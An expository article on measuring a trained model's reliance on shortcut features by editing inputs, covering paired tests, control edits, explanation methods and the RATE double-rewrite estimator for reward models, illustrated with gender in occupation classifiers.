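# Testing a trained model for shortcut reliance by editing its inputs, and how this compares with causal retraining

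## What shortcut reliance is and why accuracy does not reveal it

A trained model relies on a shortcut when its output depends on a feature that predicted the correct answer in the training data but is irrelevant to the task. Such a feature may stop predicting the answer once the model is in use, and the model then fails in ways that could not be foreseen from its earlier test scores. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) collects cases from across deep learning. Image classifiers recognised cows on grassland but missed them on beaches, because most of the training photographs of cows had grass in them. A network that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from one group of hospitals did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and could guess fairly well using that hospital's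 pneumonia rate.

The same thing can happen with text. In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) gathered 397,340 short English biographies from the web, covering 28 occupations. They removed the first sentence of each biography, which names the job, and trained classifiers to predict the person's occupation from the rest. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) narrowed the task to a choice between attorney and paralegal, with the person's gender as the shortcut. For their main experiments, they fine-tuned (further trained) language models on biographies in which gender and occupation matched 95% of the time.

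Suppose a training set has 100 attorneys, 95 of them men, and 100 paralegals, 95 of them women. The association between gender and occupation in this set is a spurious correlation. A classifier trained on it may rely on the name and pronouns when it should rely on the work described.

### Correlation, encoding and reliance

People easily confuse three claims about such a classifier. The first is that gender correlates with the label in the biographies, which anyone can check by counting. The second is that the model encodes gender, meaning that someone can recover the person's gender from the network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. The third is that the output depends on gender, meaning that changing only the gender in the text changes the answer or its probability. Reliance is this causal effect of the feature on the output. A correlation in the data does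 not imply reliance, since a classifier trained on these biographies might have learned to use only the job descriptions.

A model that encodes a property does not necessarily rely on it. Researchers usually test for encoding with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the property from the model's activations. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Some were trained only on sentences whose main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Probes still predicted tense from these models' activations with 78 to 83% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, and did about as well on models trained on mixed tenses. Much of the tense information came from the pretrained word vectors. When the researchers started from random vectors instead, the probe's accuracy fell to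 between 60 and 63%.

These were small sentence encoders, but the point has held up on larger models. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) concluded that testing whether a model uses information requires removing it from the representation and seeing whether the behaviour changes. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *Decodability is Not Causality*. They had Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open language model, label factual statements true or false under an instruction to answer wrongly. They then broke an existing truth probe down into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a sum of many components. Of the 100 features most aligned with the probe, only 12 were also among the 100 to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Deleting features that were on both lists flipped the answer on 13 to 27% of statements, depending on how many were deleted. Deleting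 features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and deleting random features flipped 1%.

The large effect of the overlapping features is not very surprising, because the selection already favoured features that change the answer. The 6% for the probe-only features is more informative, because the probe gave them a lot of weight. When the researchers ranked features on one half of the data and deleted them on the other, the gap narrowed to 12.2% for the overlapping features against 8.5% for the probe-only ones, so the probe-only features do have some effect. These results cover only one probe at one layer. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) reports a similar result for language models that predict sequences from a hidden Markov model (a process with unobserved states). Simple statistics of adjacent symbols were easy to decode from the activations, but interventions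 suggested that the model used a richer representation where the task required one.

### What a test set with the same correlation can show

Standard practice is to split one dataset at random into training and test sets. The split is meant to make the two sets alike, so they also share spurious correlations.

One classifier for the biographies might use only names and pronouns, and output "attorney" for every man and "paralegal" for every woman. Another might ignore gender, go by the work described, and get 95% right. On a test set with the same make-up as the training set, the gender-only classifier also gets 95% right, because 95 of the 100 attorneys are men and 95 of the 100 paralegals are women. If we reverse the association between gender and occupation, as Matton and colleagues did for their test data, the gender-only classifier's accuracy falls to 5% and the other's stays at 95%.

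In a toy example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons in images where stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same layout but dropped to random guessing when the shapes changed position. At least three rules could classify the original images, based on shape, location, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Testing on more images with the same layout cannot distinguish between these rules.

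The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, by Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), calls this kind of training underspecified, meaning that several features each allow perfect accuracy on the training set. The data then don't determine which one the model should use. Networks tend to use the simplest, and pronouns are much simpler than a description of someone's legal work.

The correlation in the biography data is 95%, so the five female attorneys and five male paralegals in the training set provide some evidence against the shortcut. These ten biographies are a twentieth of the data and have little effect on an average over all 200.

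A test set from a new source can reveal a problem, as the scans from new hospitals did. But data from a new source usually differ in many ways at once, so a fall in accuracy does not show which feature was responsible.

### Why comparing groups is not enough

Sorting the test biographies by gender and comparing accuracy does not reveal the gender-only classifier's shortcut. The classifier labels every man an attorney and every woman a paralegal, so it is right about the 95 attorneys among the 100 men and the 95 paralegals among the 100 women. Its accuracy is therefore 95% in both groups.

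Comparing men and women within an occupation works better here. The gender-only classifier recognises every male attorney and no female attorney. De-Arteaga and colleagues measured the gap in true positive rates between men and women for all 28 occupations. Their simplest classifier, which uses only the presence or absence of words in a text, correctly identified 71% of male surgeons and 54.5% of female surgeons.

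The words "he" and "she" may explain part of that gap, but not all of it. De-Arteaga and colleagues also trained classifiers on biographies from which they had deleted first names, gendered pronouns and titles such as "Mr". The gaps shrank but remained, and they still correlated with the share of women in each occupation (0.74 for the word-occurrence classifier, against 0.85 with the gendered words left in). Something else in the texts therefore differed between men and women. A separate classifier predicted a person's gender from the cleaned text with 65.5 to 68.2% accuracy, on a sample balanced so that occupation gave no clue to gender. The researchers suggest that men and women may describe themselves differently or specialise differently within an occupation.

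A gap in accuracy between groups mixes the effect of a feature with the effect of whatever accompanies it. A gap between genders therefore measures how gender correlates with the model's success, and it can appear even if the model doesn't rely on pronouns. Overall accuracy can fail to reveal reliance on pronouns even when that reliance is total.

To isolate the gendered words, De-Arteaga and colleagues edited the test biographies. They removed first names, swapped the pronouns and titles for those of the other gender, and left the rest as it was. The predicted occupation changed for 4.6 to 12.2% of biographies, depending on the classifier. Those changes can only come from the edit. (What to do when an edit alters more than it should is a problem of its own, and even here removing a name is a slightly different operation from swapping one.)

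### The causal graph

A causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which, makes the difference between sorting and editing precise. In the graph that Matton and colleagues assume, the label (here, the occupation) produces the relevant content, which is the duties and employers that a biography mentions. Both this content and the shortcut, gender, shape the text, with gender doing so through names and pronouns. The graph also includes an association between gender and the label, without assuming a cause for it.

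The association between pronoun and occupation may come from a confounder, a common cause of both. The decade in which someone entered the profession could be one, if it influenced both who entered and at what rank. The association may also come from selection, for example if the websites in the sample happened to publish more biographies of male attorneys. In either case, writing "she" in a biography does not make its subject a paralegal. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) covers both confounding and selection.

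The graph also shows why ordinary training produces reliance. Suppose that among people in the training data whose job content fits an attorney and a paralegal equally well, 95% of the men are attorneys, compared with 5% of the women. A model that matched this data perfectly would give those probabilities. For a woman whose job content favours attorney by 19 to 1, gender favours paralegal by 19 to 1, so the two cancel and the model gives attorney a probability of 50%. Gender carries real information about the label in this dataset, so a model that uses it will generally have lower error there. Choosing between models by their score on a test set that matches the training data therefore tends to favour those that use the shortcut.

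Observing means comparing unedited biographies of men with unedited biographies of women. The two groups also differ in everything associated with gender, including occupation. Intervening means changing the gender in a single biography, keeping the relevant content fixed, and running the model on both versions. The association between gender and occupation doesn't affect this comparison, because the person editing the text chose the gender.

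Veitch and colleagues use this idea to define what it would be for a model to have no reliance at all. Write X(z) for the text as it would have been if the feature had had the value z, with everything that the feature does not affect left alone. A model f is counterfactually invariant to the feature if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′))

for every pair of values z and z′. For the biographies, the classifier must give the same output for the version with a man's name and pronouns as for the version with a woman's. This is a demand on every single text, and a much stricter one than equal accuracy.

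If the graph is right, an invariant model's scores on unedited data have the same distribution for male and female attorneys, and likewise for paralegals. This condition is necessary for invariance but not sufficient, because changing the pronouns could raise some women's scores and lower others' with no difference in the totals. The graph is also a simplification. It assumes that gender affects only names and pronouns once the occupation is fixed, but gender remained partly predictable from the cleaned biographies even with occupation balanced. With real texts, a gap within an occupation is therefore a reason to run an intervention but cannot replace one.

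The tester also has to specify which feature the intervention sets. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that swapping pronouns tests what the classifier would predict if the biography had used the words for the other gender, not what it would predict if the person had been of the other gender, because then her schooling, career and way of describing herself might all have been different. The narrower question about words is usually the right one for a test of shortcut reliance, since it concerns something the model receives as input.

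### Who decides that a dependence is spurious

Editing inputs cannot settle whether a model's dependence on a feature is a fault, because that depends on what people want the model to do. Veitch and colleagues informally define a spurious correlation as a model's dependence on something that an analyst thinks should not matter. (It is less confusing to keep "spurious correlation" for the association in the data and to call the model's dependence "reliance".) Mucsányi and colleagues likewise hold that humans define the task and that the data do not contain it. In the star-and-moon images, location would have been the right feature if someone had wanted to detect location.

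In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) use "bias" descriptively, to mean a systematic shift in decisions caused by an attribute of the input. They leave whether the shift is unfair or inappropriate to a later judgement in context. In one of their tests, Claude Sonnet 4 had to approve or reject loan applications that came in pairs, identical except for a sentence about the applicant's religion. Across 2,500 applications, it approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Few people would defend religion as a criterion for lending. In a hiring test, QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, was 4 percentage points more likely to select candidates for interview when their résumés showed better Spanish. That could be a shortcut, or a good reason if the job involves Spanish-speaking clients. The statistics look alike in both cases, so someone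 who knows the job has to decide which it is.

People who want to remove a model's dependence on a shortcut can leave its parameters unchanged and modify its inputs, or the signals inside the network while it runs. They can also retrain the model with the correlation between the shortcut and the label deliberately broken.

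## Measuring reliance by editing one feature

To measure how much a model relies on a feature, a tester edits that feature in many inputs and observes how the outputs change. The model's parameters stay frozen during the test.

### The paired test

The tester first chooses a feature specific enough to edit, such as the first name, pronouns and titles in the attorney and paralegal biographies. The edit also has to make sense for the inputs. For example, *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* (Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar, 2021) tested whether an image classifier used people to detect tennis rackets by starting with photographs that contained both.

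The tester can make the edit by rule, by hand or with a generative model. Plumb and colleagues covered the people with grey boxes, taking care not to cover the racket. The tester then runs the model on both versions with the same settings and records its decisions and, where available, its probabilities. In the tennis example, hiding the people changed the prediction for 63% of the photographs. Finally, the tester runs a significance test to check whether chance could easily have produced a difference of that size.

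Some of the original biographies are of men and others are of women. If the tester always subtracts the original's score from the edited version's, an advantage for men comes out negative for the men's biographies and positive for the women's, and the two can cancel. Always subtracting the score of the woman's version from that of the man's version avoids this.

### Four measures of reliance

Let p be the probability that the model gives to "attorney".

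- The flip rate is the share of pairs in which the model's decision differs between the two versions.
- The average effect is the mean of p for the man's version minus p for the woman's version. If the model outputs only decisions, "attorney" counts as 1 and "paralegal" as 0.
- The shift in log-odds is the same mean difference, but with log(p / (1 − p)) in place of p.
- The spurious score comes from Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They take inputs that lack the shortcut and that the model does not assign to the shortcut's class, insert the shortcut, and count the share that the model now assigns to that class.

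These measures can give different results for the same model. An increase of 0.5 in log-odds raises a probability of 50% to 62%, but raises 99% only to 99.4%. The flip rate counts neither change if the decision stays the same. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-32B, an open language model, whether biographies described professors or nurses. Changing a biography from a man's to a woman's lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, but the flip rate was only 0.7 percentage points higher than for a paraphrase that left gender alone. The log-odds had a standard deviation of roughly 15 to 20, so few biographies were close enough to the boundary for a shift of 0.5 to change the decision. Someone who uses only the decisions could reasonably ignore the effect on these biographies, but not on a set with many borderline cases.

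The average effect can be zero even when a model relies on gender. For example, the model might favour men in biographies about litigation and women in biographies about family law, so that the two effects cancel out. The flip rate could reveal this reliance, but it does not show who benefits, so both measures are worth reporting.

### A worked example

Suppose a tester has 1,000 biographies, each with a male and a female version. The model predicts "attorney" for the man and "paralegal" for the woman in 60 pairs, the reverse in 25, and the same occupation for both in the other 915.

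The flip rate is (60 + 25) / 1,000, or 8.5%. The average effect on decisions is (60 − 25) / 1,000, so the man's version receives "attorney" 3.5 percentage points more often.

McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no outcomes, uses only the 85 pairs in which the answers differ. If gender had no systematic effect, each of these flips would be equally likely to go either way, and we would expect about 42 or 43 in each direction. The test statistic is

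(60 − 25)² / (60 + 25) = 1,225 / 85 ≈ 14.4.

Values above 3.84 occur by chance about 5% of the time, and values of 14.4 or more occur less than 0.02% of the time. The approximate 95% confidence interval for the average effect is 1.7 to 5.3 points.

If the 85 flips had split 45 to 40, the flip rate would still be 8.5%, but the average effect would be 0.5 points and the statistic would be 25 / 85, or about 0.3. That would be no evidence of a systematic preference. With only a handful of flips, an exact binomial test is safer than this approximation. The test also assumes that the pairs are independent, so ten edited versions of one biography do not count as ten pairs.

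Arcuschin and colleagues applied McNemar's test to their paired accept-or-reject decisions. When the decision flipped within a pair, they also checked whether the model had cited the attribute as a reason, because they were looking for influences missing from the model's explanations.

### Removing a feature and inserting it

Removing a shortcut and inserting it can give very different flip rates for the same model. For example, a racket detector's log-odds might start at −6, rise by 4 if a racket is visible, and rise by another 4 if a person is visible. When both are visible, the log-odds are 2, a probability of 88%. Hiding the person lowers this to 12%, so the model no longer reports a racket. Inserting a person into a photograph with neither raises the probability from about 0.2% to 12%, which is still too low for the model to report a racket. On photographs like these, the flip rate is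 100% for removal and 0% for insertion, although the person changes the log-odds by 4 in both cases.

A test that only removes a feature can also miss reliance that inserting the feature would reveal. Suppose a classifier of hand X-rays can recognise young children either by their bones or by a hospital tag, and either is enough. Removing the tag from a child's X-ray doesn't change the model's prediction, because the bones are still enough. Inserting the tag into an adult's X-ray makes the model classify the adult as a child.

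The real tennis racket detector looks more like the first example. On unedited photographs, it found 86.6% of rackets when a person was present and 41.2% when nobody was, a gap of 45.4 points. When there was no racket, accuracy differed by only 0.5 points between photographs with and without a person. These groups of photographs may differ in other ways, but the results suggest that removing people would reveal much more than inserting them. The 0.5-point difference still matters, because photographs with people and no racket are so common that they accounted for roughly 40% of the model's errors.

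The spurious score measures only the effect of inserting a feature, which suits experiments in which researchers plant the shortcut themselves. For example, *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a test in which researchers insert a patch into pictures of ships and check whether the classifier labels them as dogs. For a shortcut that occurs naturally, it is better to test both insertion and removal where possible and to report the results separately. Swapping "he" for "she" removes one cue and inserts another, so a swap alone cannot separate the two effects.

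### Why the test needs a control edit

Language models usually sample their answers from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can lead to different decisions. If a model approves a loan application with probability 90%, two independent runs will disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), even if the application is unchanged. Comparing probabilities, or averaging over many runs, largely removes this noise.

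Editing one feature does not control for the model's sensitivity to wording. Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, changed its answer to 14.9% of them. When they instead paraphrased one sentence of each question without changing the gender, 14.1% of the answers changed. The similar rates suggest that almost any edit would have changed about as many answers, so the first figure alone could overstate the model's reliance on gender.

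A control edit changes the input but leaves both the tested feature and the relevant content alone. It should change about as many words as the edit under test, because changing more words can itself raise the flip rate. Yang and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, with paraphrases that changed between 5% and 60% of the text. As that share increased, the flip rate rose from 6% to 14% on whether a patient could manage at home, and from 5% to 13% on whether the patient needed a visit.

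One study compared edits with matched paraphrases on MedPerturb, a set of 100 patient descriptions on which earlier work had reported that gender and writing style affected models' medical advice. Of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 had effects larger than the variation between repeated runs of the same prompt. Twelve of those 14 were no longer significant when compared with a matched paraphrase, so controlling only for random sampling would have been misleading. Across all measures, 5 of 120 tests were significant, and none of them concerned gender.

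To check whether such a strict comparison would hide real effects, the researchers asked the models "Is this patient male?" before and after the gender swap. The flip rate was 87% for the smaller model and 96% for the larger one, far above the control. So the test can detect an effect, but this check is little evidence that it can detect modest ones in 100 descriptions. A paraphrase may also change the meaning slightly, which raises the flip rate that the edit under test must exceed. The null results for gender therefore mean that the effect of the swap was indistinguishable from that of rewording, but not necessarily zero.

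A control matters most when the measure is a flip rate. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) reports that irrelevant signs of authority changed 5.8% of language models' decisions and demographic details changed 2.2%. The 2.2% is hard to interpret without knowing how many decisions change after a neutral edit of the same size. Random noise affects directional measures less, because it is about as likely to flip a decision one way as the other. If a control edit flipped 80 decisions in the worked example, a flip rate of 8.5% would look unremarkable, but noise would still rarely split 85 flips into 60 and 25. A control is still useful for directional measures because a rewording can push decisions in one direction, for instance by making a text sound more formal.

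### Replacing half of the input

Some tasks have inputs in two parts, and a model can take a shortcut by using only one of them. In natural language inference, the model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). In MNLI, a widely used dataset for this task, many of the answers can be predicted from the hypothesis alone. In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) trained a model on only the hypotheses. It reached 61.7% accuracy, compared with 35.4% for always choosing the most common label. This result shows that the data contain a spurious correlation, but it doesn't show that a model trained on both parts relies on it.

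Their Counterfactual Attentiveness Test addresses the second question. It starts with pairs that the model does not label neutral, and replaces each premise with a random one from elsewhere in the dataset. For example, replacing the premise "A man is playing a guitar" with "The bank closes at five" changes the right answer for the hypothesis "A man is making music" from entailment to neutral. A model that uses the premise should change its answer, so here a high flip rate is good and a low one indicates reliance on the hypothesis alone. The researchers repeated the replacement five times for each pair and averaged the results.

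The test works only if two random halves are unrelated. The researchers checked 50 edited examples from each of ten datasets by hand, and the answer should have changed in 92 to 100% of them. They dropped an eleventh dataset, SNLI, because its sentences come from image captions and often seem to describe the same person. Neutral was the correct label for only 70% of its edited examples.

On RTE, a smaller inference dataset, the fine-tuned models changed their answers in 97 to 100% of cases. On MNLI the figure ranged from 46.9 to 81.8%, so these models often kept their answer when the premise had become irrelevant. On SQuAD2.0, a reading comprehension dataset, models that received only part of the input did very well, but models that received all of it changed their answers at least 97.6% of the time. A strong correlation in the data therefore did not reliably indicate that a model relied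 on it.

GPT-3 gave a more surprising result. With no examples in its prompt, it changed its answer on 92.9% of the edited MNLI pairs. With three examples of each label, this fell to 62.0%, but accuracy on ordinary test data rose, so someone who measured only accuracy would have seen the examples as purely an improvement.

Adding randomly re-paired examples to the training data raised the score of T5-large, one of the fine-tuned models, from 71.5 to 99.7% on MNLI, with accuracy unchanged at 89.3%. This is weak evidence that the training fixed shortcut reliance in general, because the added examples had the same form as the test. Random pairs also rarely share many words, so a model could do well by checking for shared words, which is another shortcut. The models all date from 2023 or earlier, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest, but the design still works for any task with a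 two-part input.

### Do explanations reveal an unknown shortcut?

All these tests require someone to name the feature first. Explanation methods, which try to show what a trained model bases its output on, might avoid this. Adebayo and colleagues asked whether explanations would alert an engineer that a model she received relies on a hospital tag in X-rays, if she did not already know about the tag.

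They trained classifiers on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of ten dog breeds. In some training sets, they marked one class with a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a model as reliant on a signal if its spurious score was above 0.85, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for every signal and class. Their results therefore concern very strong reliance, which should be the easiest to detect.

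Saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influence the output, worked fairly well for a tag that the tester already suspected. On tagged hand X-rays, maps from models that relied on the tag scored 0.65 to 0.81 for similarity to an ideal map that highlights only the tag (identical images score 1 and unrelated ones almost 0). For the blurred background, the similarity was only 0.13 to 0.21. Maps from normal models also scored 0.46 to 0.61 against the ideal tag map, so a highlighted tag was not good evidence that the model used it. Plumb and colleagues show the opposite error in a tennis photograph, where the saliency map suggests that the person did not matter, yet the model missed the racket after they removed the person.

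Adebayo and colleagues found that the maps did not indicate a problem when the images contained no tag, though their numbers are a little more ambiguous. For three of the four mapping methods, the maps from reliant and normal models had a similarity of only 0.32 to 0.42, mostly within the range the researchers describe as weak. So the maps did differ, but an engineer with a single model has no normal one to compare it with.

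Concept scores measure how strongly a class depends on a concept that the tester defines with example images. The scores detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers supplied these as concepts, but not the blur. When the researchers tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist and finger joints, the scores did not distinguish reliant models from normal ones. Rankings of the most influential training examples had a similar limitation. Tagged training images moved up the ranking when the test image was tagged, but the tester had to know to choose a tagged image.

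The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog breed classifier. Among people not warned about shortcuts, the median rating for a model that relied on one was 4 with predictions alone and 3 with any of the three kinds of explanation. The explanations made people more doubtful, but not enough to reject the model. Among those who were warned, only the group shown concept scores rejected it, with a median of 2.

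Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations contain more information than people can see in them. For each planted signal, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 normal models, using simple images of shapes. They then trained a separate classifier to tell from an explanation which kind of model had produced it. Given saliency maps from new models, this classifier was right 72 to 83% of the time on one dataset and at least 98.7% on the other, compared with 50% for guessing. It often succeeded even with images that lacked the signal and belonged to an unrelated class. But it had learned from dozens of models with the same planted signal, so its builders already knew the shortcut. The explanations do contain the information, but the result doesn't show that an engineer with one suspicious model could extract it.

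More recent work tries to make this information visible by combining many explanations. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) points out that a single map may miss a shortcut that the model uses consistently, especially if the shortcut's position varies. Its summaries of many maps revealed reliance that had very little effect on accuracy. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) is also more optimistic than Adebayo and colleagues, noting that audits using explanations have repeatedly found non-obvious failures in accurate models. These audits show that explanations can reveal failures, but not how often they miss them.

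*Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) gives a better idea of the misses because the researchers planted the spurious correlations themselves. They added five to audio datasets, and the classifiers learned four of them as shortcuts. The method, which looks for recurring concepts in explanations of many recordings, clearly identified three. For the fourth, which was wind, it reported only a continuous sound. It raised no false alarms for models without a shortcut. A tester could follow up the vague result for wind by inserting different continuous sounds into recordings to see which of them changes the output.

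## Correcting for edits that change too much

A rule can swap "he" for "she" and leave every other word alone. But features such as sentiment or tone run through a whole text, so testers usually have a language model rewrite it. Even when instructed to change only the sentiment, the language model often also fixes typos, changes the length or makes the style more formal. If the audited model responds to these off-target changes, the tester will mistake their effect for an effect of sentiment.

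In *RATE* (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator), Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) correct for edits that change too much by rewriting every text twice. They study reward models, which score a language model's responses and stand in for human preferences during its training.

### Three estimators

Let W be 1 for a positive text and 0 for a negative one, and let R(y) be the reward for text y. (The reward also depends on the prompt, which stays the same throughout.) Write Y(1) and Y(0) for the positive and negative versions of one text, identical in everything else. There are three effects that a tester might want to know:

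- The effect on the treated, ATT = E[R(Y(1)) − R(Y(0)) | W = 1], is the average among texts that were positive to begin with.
- The effect on the untreated, ATU = E[R(Y(1)) − R(Y(0)) | W = 0], is the average among texts that were negative.
- The effect on all texts, ATE = P(W = 1) × ATT + P(W = 0) × ATU, weights the two by how common each type is.

ATT and ATU can differ a lot, for example if a reward model penalises negativity mainly in texts on cheerful subjects.

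Nobody observes both versions of a text, so the tester has to estimate these effects. Re(y, w) denotes the editor's rewrite of y with sentiment w.

- The naive estimator uses no edits. It subtracts the mean reward of the negative texts from that of the positive texts.
- The single-rewrite estimator compares each original with its rewrite. It averages R(y) − R(Re(y, 0)) over the positive originals and R(Re(y, 1)) − R(y) over the negative ones.
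- The double-rewrite estimator, which is RATE, replaces the original with a rewrite of the rewrite. It averages R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0)) over the positive originals and R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)) over the negative ones.

Both rewriting estimators give the average treatment effect on originals that have the attribute (ATT) and on those that lack it (ATU). Weighting these by the share of each kind of original gives the overall average treatment effect (ATE). The double-rewrite estimator compares two rewrites and doesn't use the original's reward, so if the editor always repairs typos, both texts are free of them.

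### A worked example

Suppose sentiment has no effect on the reward, and fixing a text's typos adds 0.5. All the originals contain typos, 70% are positive, and each has a reward of 0. This gives the following estimates, all of which should be 0.

| Editor and estimator | Positive originals (ATT) | Negative originals (ATU) | All (ATE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always repairs typos, single rewrite | 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 | 0.5 − 0 = +0.5 | −0.2 |
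| Always repairs typos, double rewrite | 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 | 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 | 0 |
| Repairs typos only when rewriting towards positive, single rewrite | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0.5 − 0 = +0.5 | +0.15 |
| Repairs typos only when rewriting towards positive, double rewrite | 0.5 − 0 = +0.5 | 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 | +0.35 |

When the editor always repairs typos, the single rewrite makes positive sentiment look harmful, because most originals are positive and their rewrites gain 0.5 from the repair. With equal numbers of positive and negative originals, the two errors would cancel in the ATE, but the ATT and ATU would still be wrong. The naive estimator happens to be right here because typos are equally common in both groups. If only the negative reviews had typos, the naive estimator would give an effect of +0.5.

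In the last two rows, whether the editor removes typos depends on the direction of the rewrite. A positive original keeps its typos when it becomes negative and loses them when it becomes positive again, so with the double rewrite the whole 0.5 counts as an effect of sentiment. The double rewrite's overall error is more than twice that of the single rewrite, so a second rewrite can make an estimate worse.

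### The two assumptions

Reber and colleagues prove that the double rewrite works under two assumptions. One is that off-target changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite. The other is that their effect on the reward is additive, so that

R = A(W, Z) + B(ξ),

where Z stands for features that the editor never alters, such as the topic, and ξ for features that it may alter, such as typos.

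In the proof for a positive original, the reward is A(0, Z) + B(ξ′) after the first rewrite and A(1, Z) + B(ξ″) after the second. Because ξ′ and ξ″ come from the same distribution, the B terms cancel in expectation when the first reward is subtracted from the second, leaving A(1, Z) − A(0, Z). By additivity, this is also the difference in reward between the original and its perfect counterfactual, since the original's typos would contribute the same amount to both. The argument for negative originals is the same.

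The theorem also assumes bounded rewards, independently sampled texts, and a population with some positive and some negative texts. Under these conditions, the estimators of all three effects are unbiased and √n-consistent, so halving their typical error takes four times as many texts. The researchers present the conditions as sufficient, to show that imperfect edits can give a correct answer. They don't claim that real editors satisfy them.

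The first assumption is stronger than it sounds, because the proof requires the editor to draw the off-target features from the same distribution whatever text it starts from. An editor that repairs half of the remaining typos at each pass violates this, even though it treats both directions alike. In the worked example, if the reward rises in proportion to the repairs, the first rewrite raises it by 0.25 and the second by another 0.125. The double rewrite then gives an ATE of +0.05, still better than the single rewrite's −0.1.

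Some evidence suggests that real edits differ depending on whether they add or remove an attribute. In tests for *RewardExplainer* (2026), GPT-5-mini rated the quality of direct rewrites at 9.38 out of 10 when they added an attribute and 7.97 when they removed one. Guiding the rewrites with evidence narrowed the gap, with ratings of 9.60 for adding and 9.32 for removing. These ratings measure overall quality, so the lower score for removal might reflect remaining traces of the attribute rather than off-target changes.

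Additivity can fail too. Suppose a reward model adds 0.3 to the score of positive reviews, but only if they have no typos. Sentiment then has no effect on the scores of originals full of typos, but the double rewrite compares two clean versions and estimates an effect of 0.3. That estimate is correct for clean text, but whether it suits the tester's purpose depends on what the model will score in use.

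Testers can instead leave the texts unedited and adjust statistically for everything in them except the feature of interest. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (2024) takes this approach and notes that the estimate can be biased if the description of the remaining text omits something important. With RATE, the tester doesn't have to list these other features but does have to trust the editor.

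### How well the correction works

To test RATE on a case with a known answer, Reber and colleagues added typos only to IMDB film reviews that began with a vowel. They then estimated the effect of beginning with a vowel on the scores from FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, an open reward model. The true effect should be close to zero. GPT-4o, which wrote the rewrites, also repaired the typos without being asked.

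One review scored −7.6 with its typos. It scored −5.6 after being rewritten to begin with a consonant, and still scored −5.6 after being rewritten again to begin with a vowel. The estimated effect is therefore −2.0 with the single rewrite and 0 with the double rewrite. Across the dataset, the naive and single-rewrite estimates moved further from zero as the researchers added more typos, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

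Two other experiments showed a smaller benefit from the second rewrite. In one, the researchers used about 9,000 reviews to estimate the effect of length on a sentiment classifier. They gradually increased the correlation between length and positive sentiment until every positive review was long. The naive estimate changed greatly, the single-rewrite estimate stayed near zero but drifted downwards, and the double-rewrite estimate did not drift. In the other, they estimated the effect of helpfulness on the reward model ArmoRM, using 5,148 responses in which they varied the correlation between helpfulness and complexity. Both rewriting estimates stayed roughly constant while the naive estimate rose. In these two experiments, then, most of the improvement came from the first rewrite. The second rewrite mattered most when the researchers had planted many typos and the editor strongly tended to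 fix them.

On real reward models, the naive estimator gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and a smaller effect for sentiment. The researchers suggest that reward models' well-known preference for long answers may be mostly an artefact of naive evaluation. They also found that a model designed to reduce this preference had improved less than it seemed to, and might have started to penalise complexity.

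The claim about length is uncertain because no one knows the true effects for these models. In one printed example, GPT-4o lengthened a terse list of the advantages of solid-state drives, and ArmoRM's reward rose from 0.134 to 0.174. When GPT-4o shortened the list again, the reward fell only to 0.163. Tidier formatting may explain why so much of the gain remained. But the shortened version still uses a full clause for its first point, where the original used four words. The double rewrite may therefore compare a long answer with a medium one, which would understate the effect of length. RATE treats length as a yes-or-no attribute and does not adjust for this.

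Later evidence also suggests that the preference for length is real in at least some models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) measured biases in five high-quality reward models and found that problems with length persisted, along with sycophancy (a preference for answers that agree with the user) and overconfidence.

### Edits that produce unnatural inputs

An edit can also create an input unlike anything in the training data. The model's response may then be due to the unfamiliar input rather than the missing feature. A second rewrite does not help if, for instance, the edit always leaves a black rectangle in only one of the two versions.

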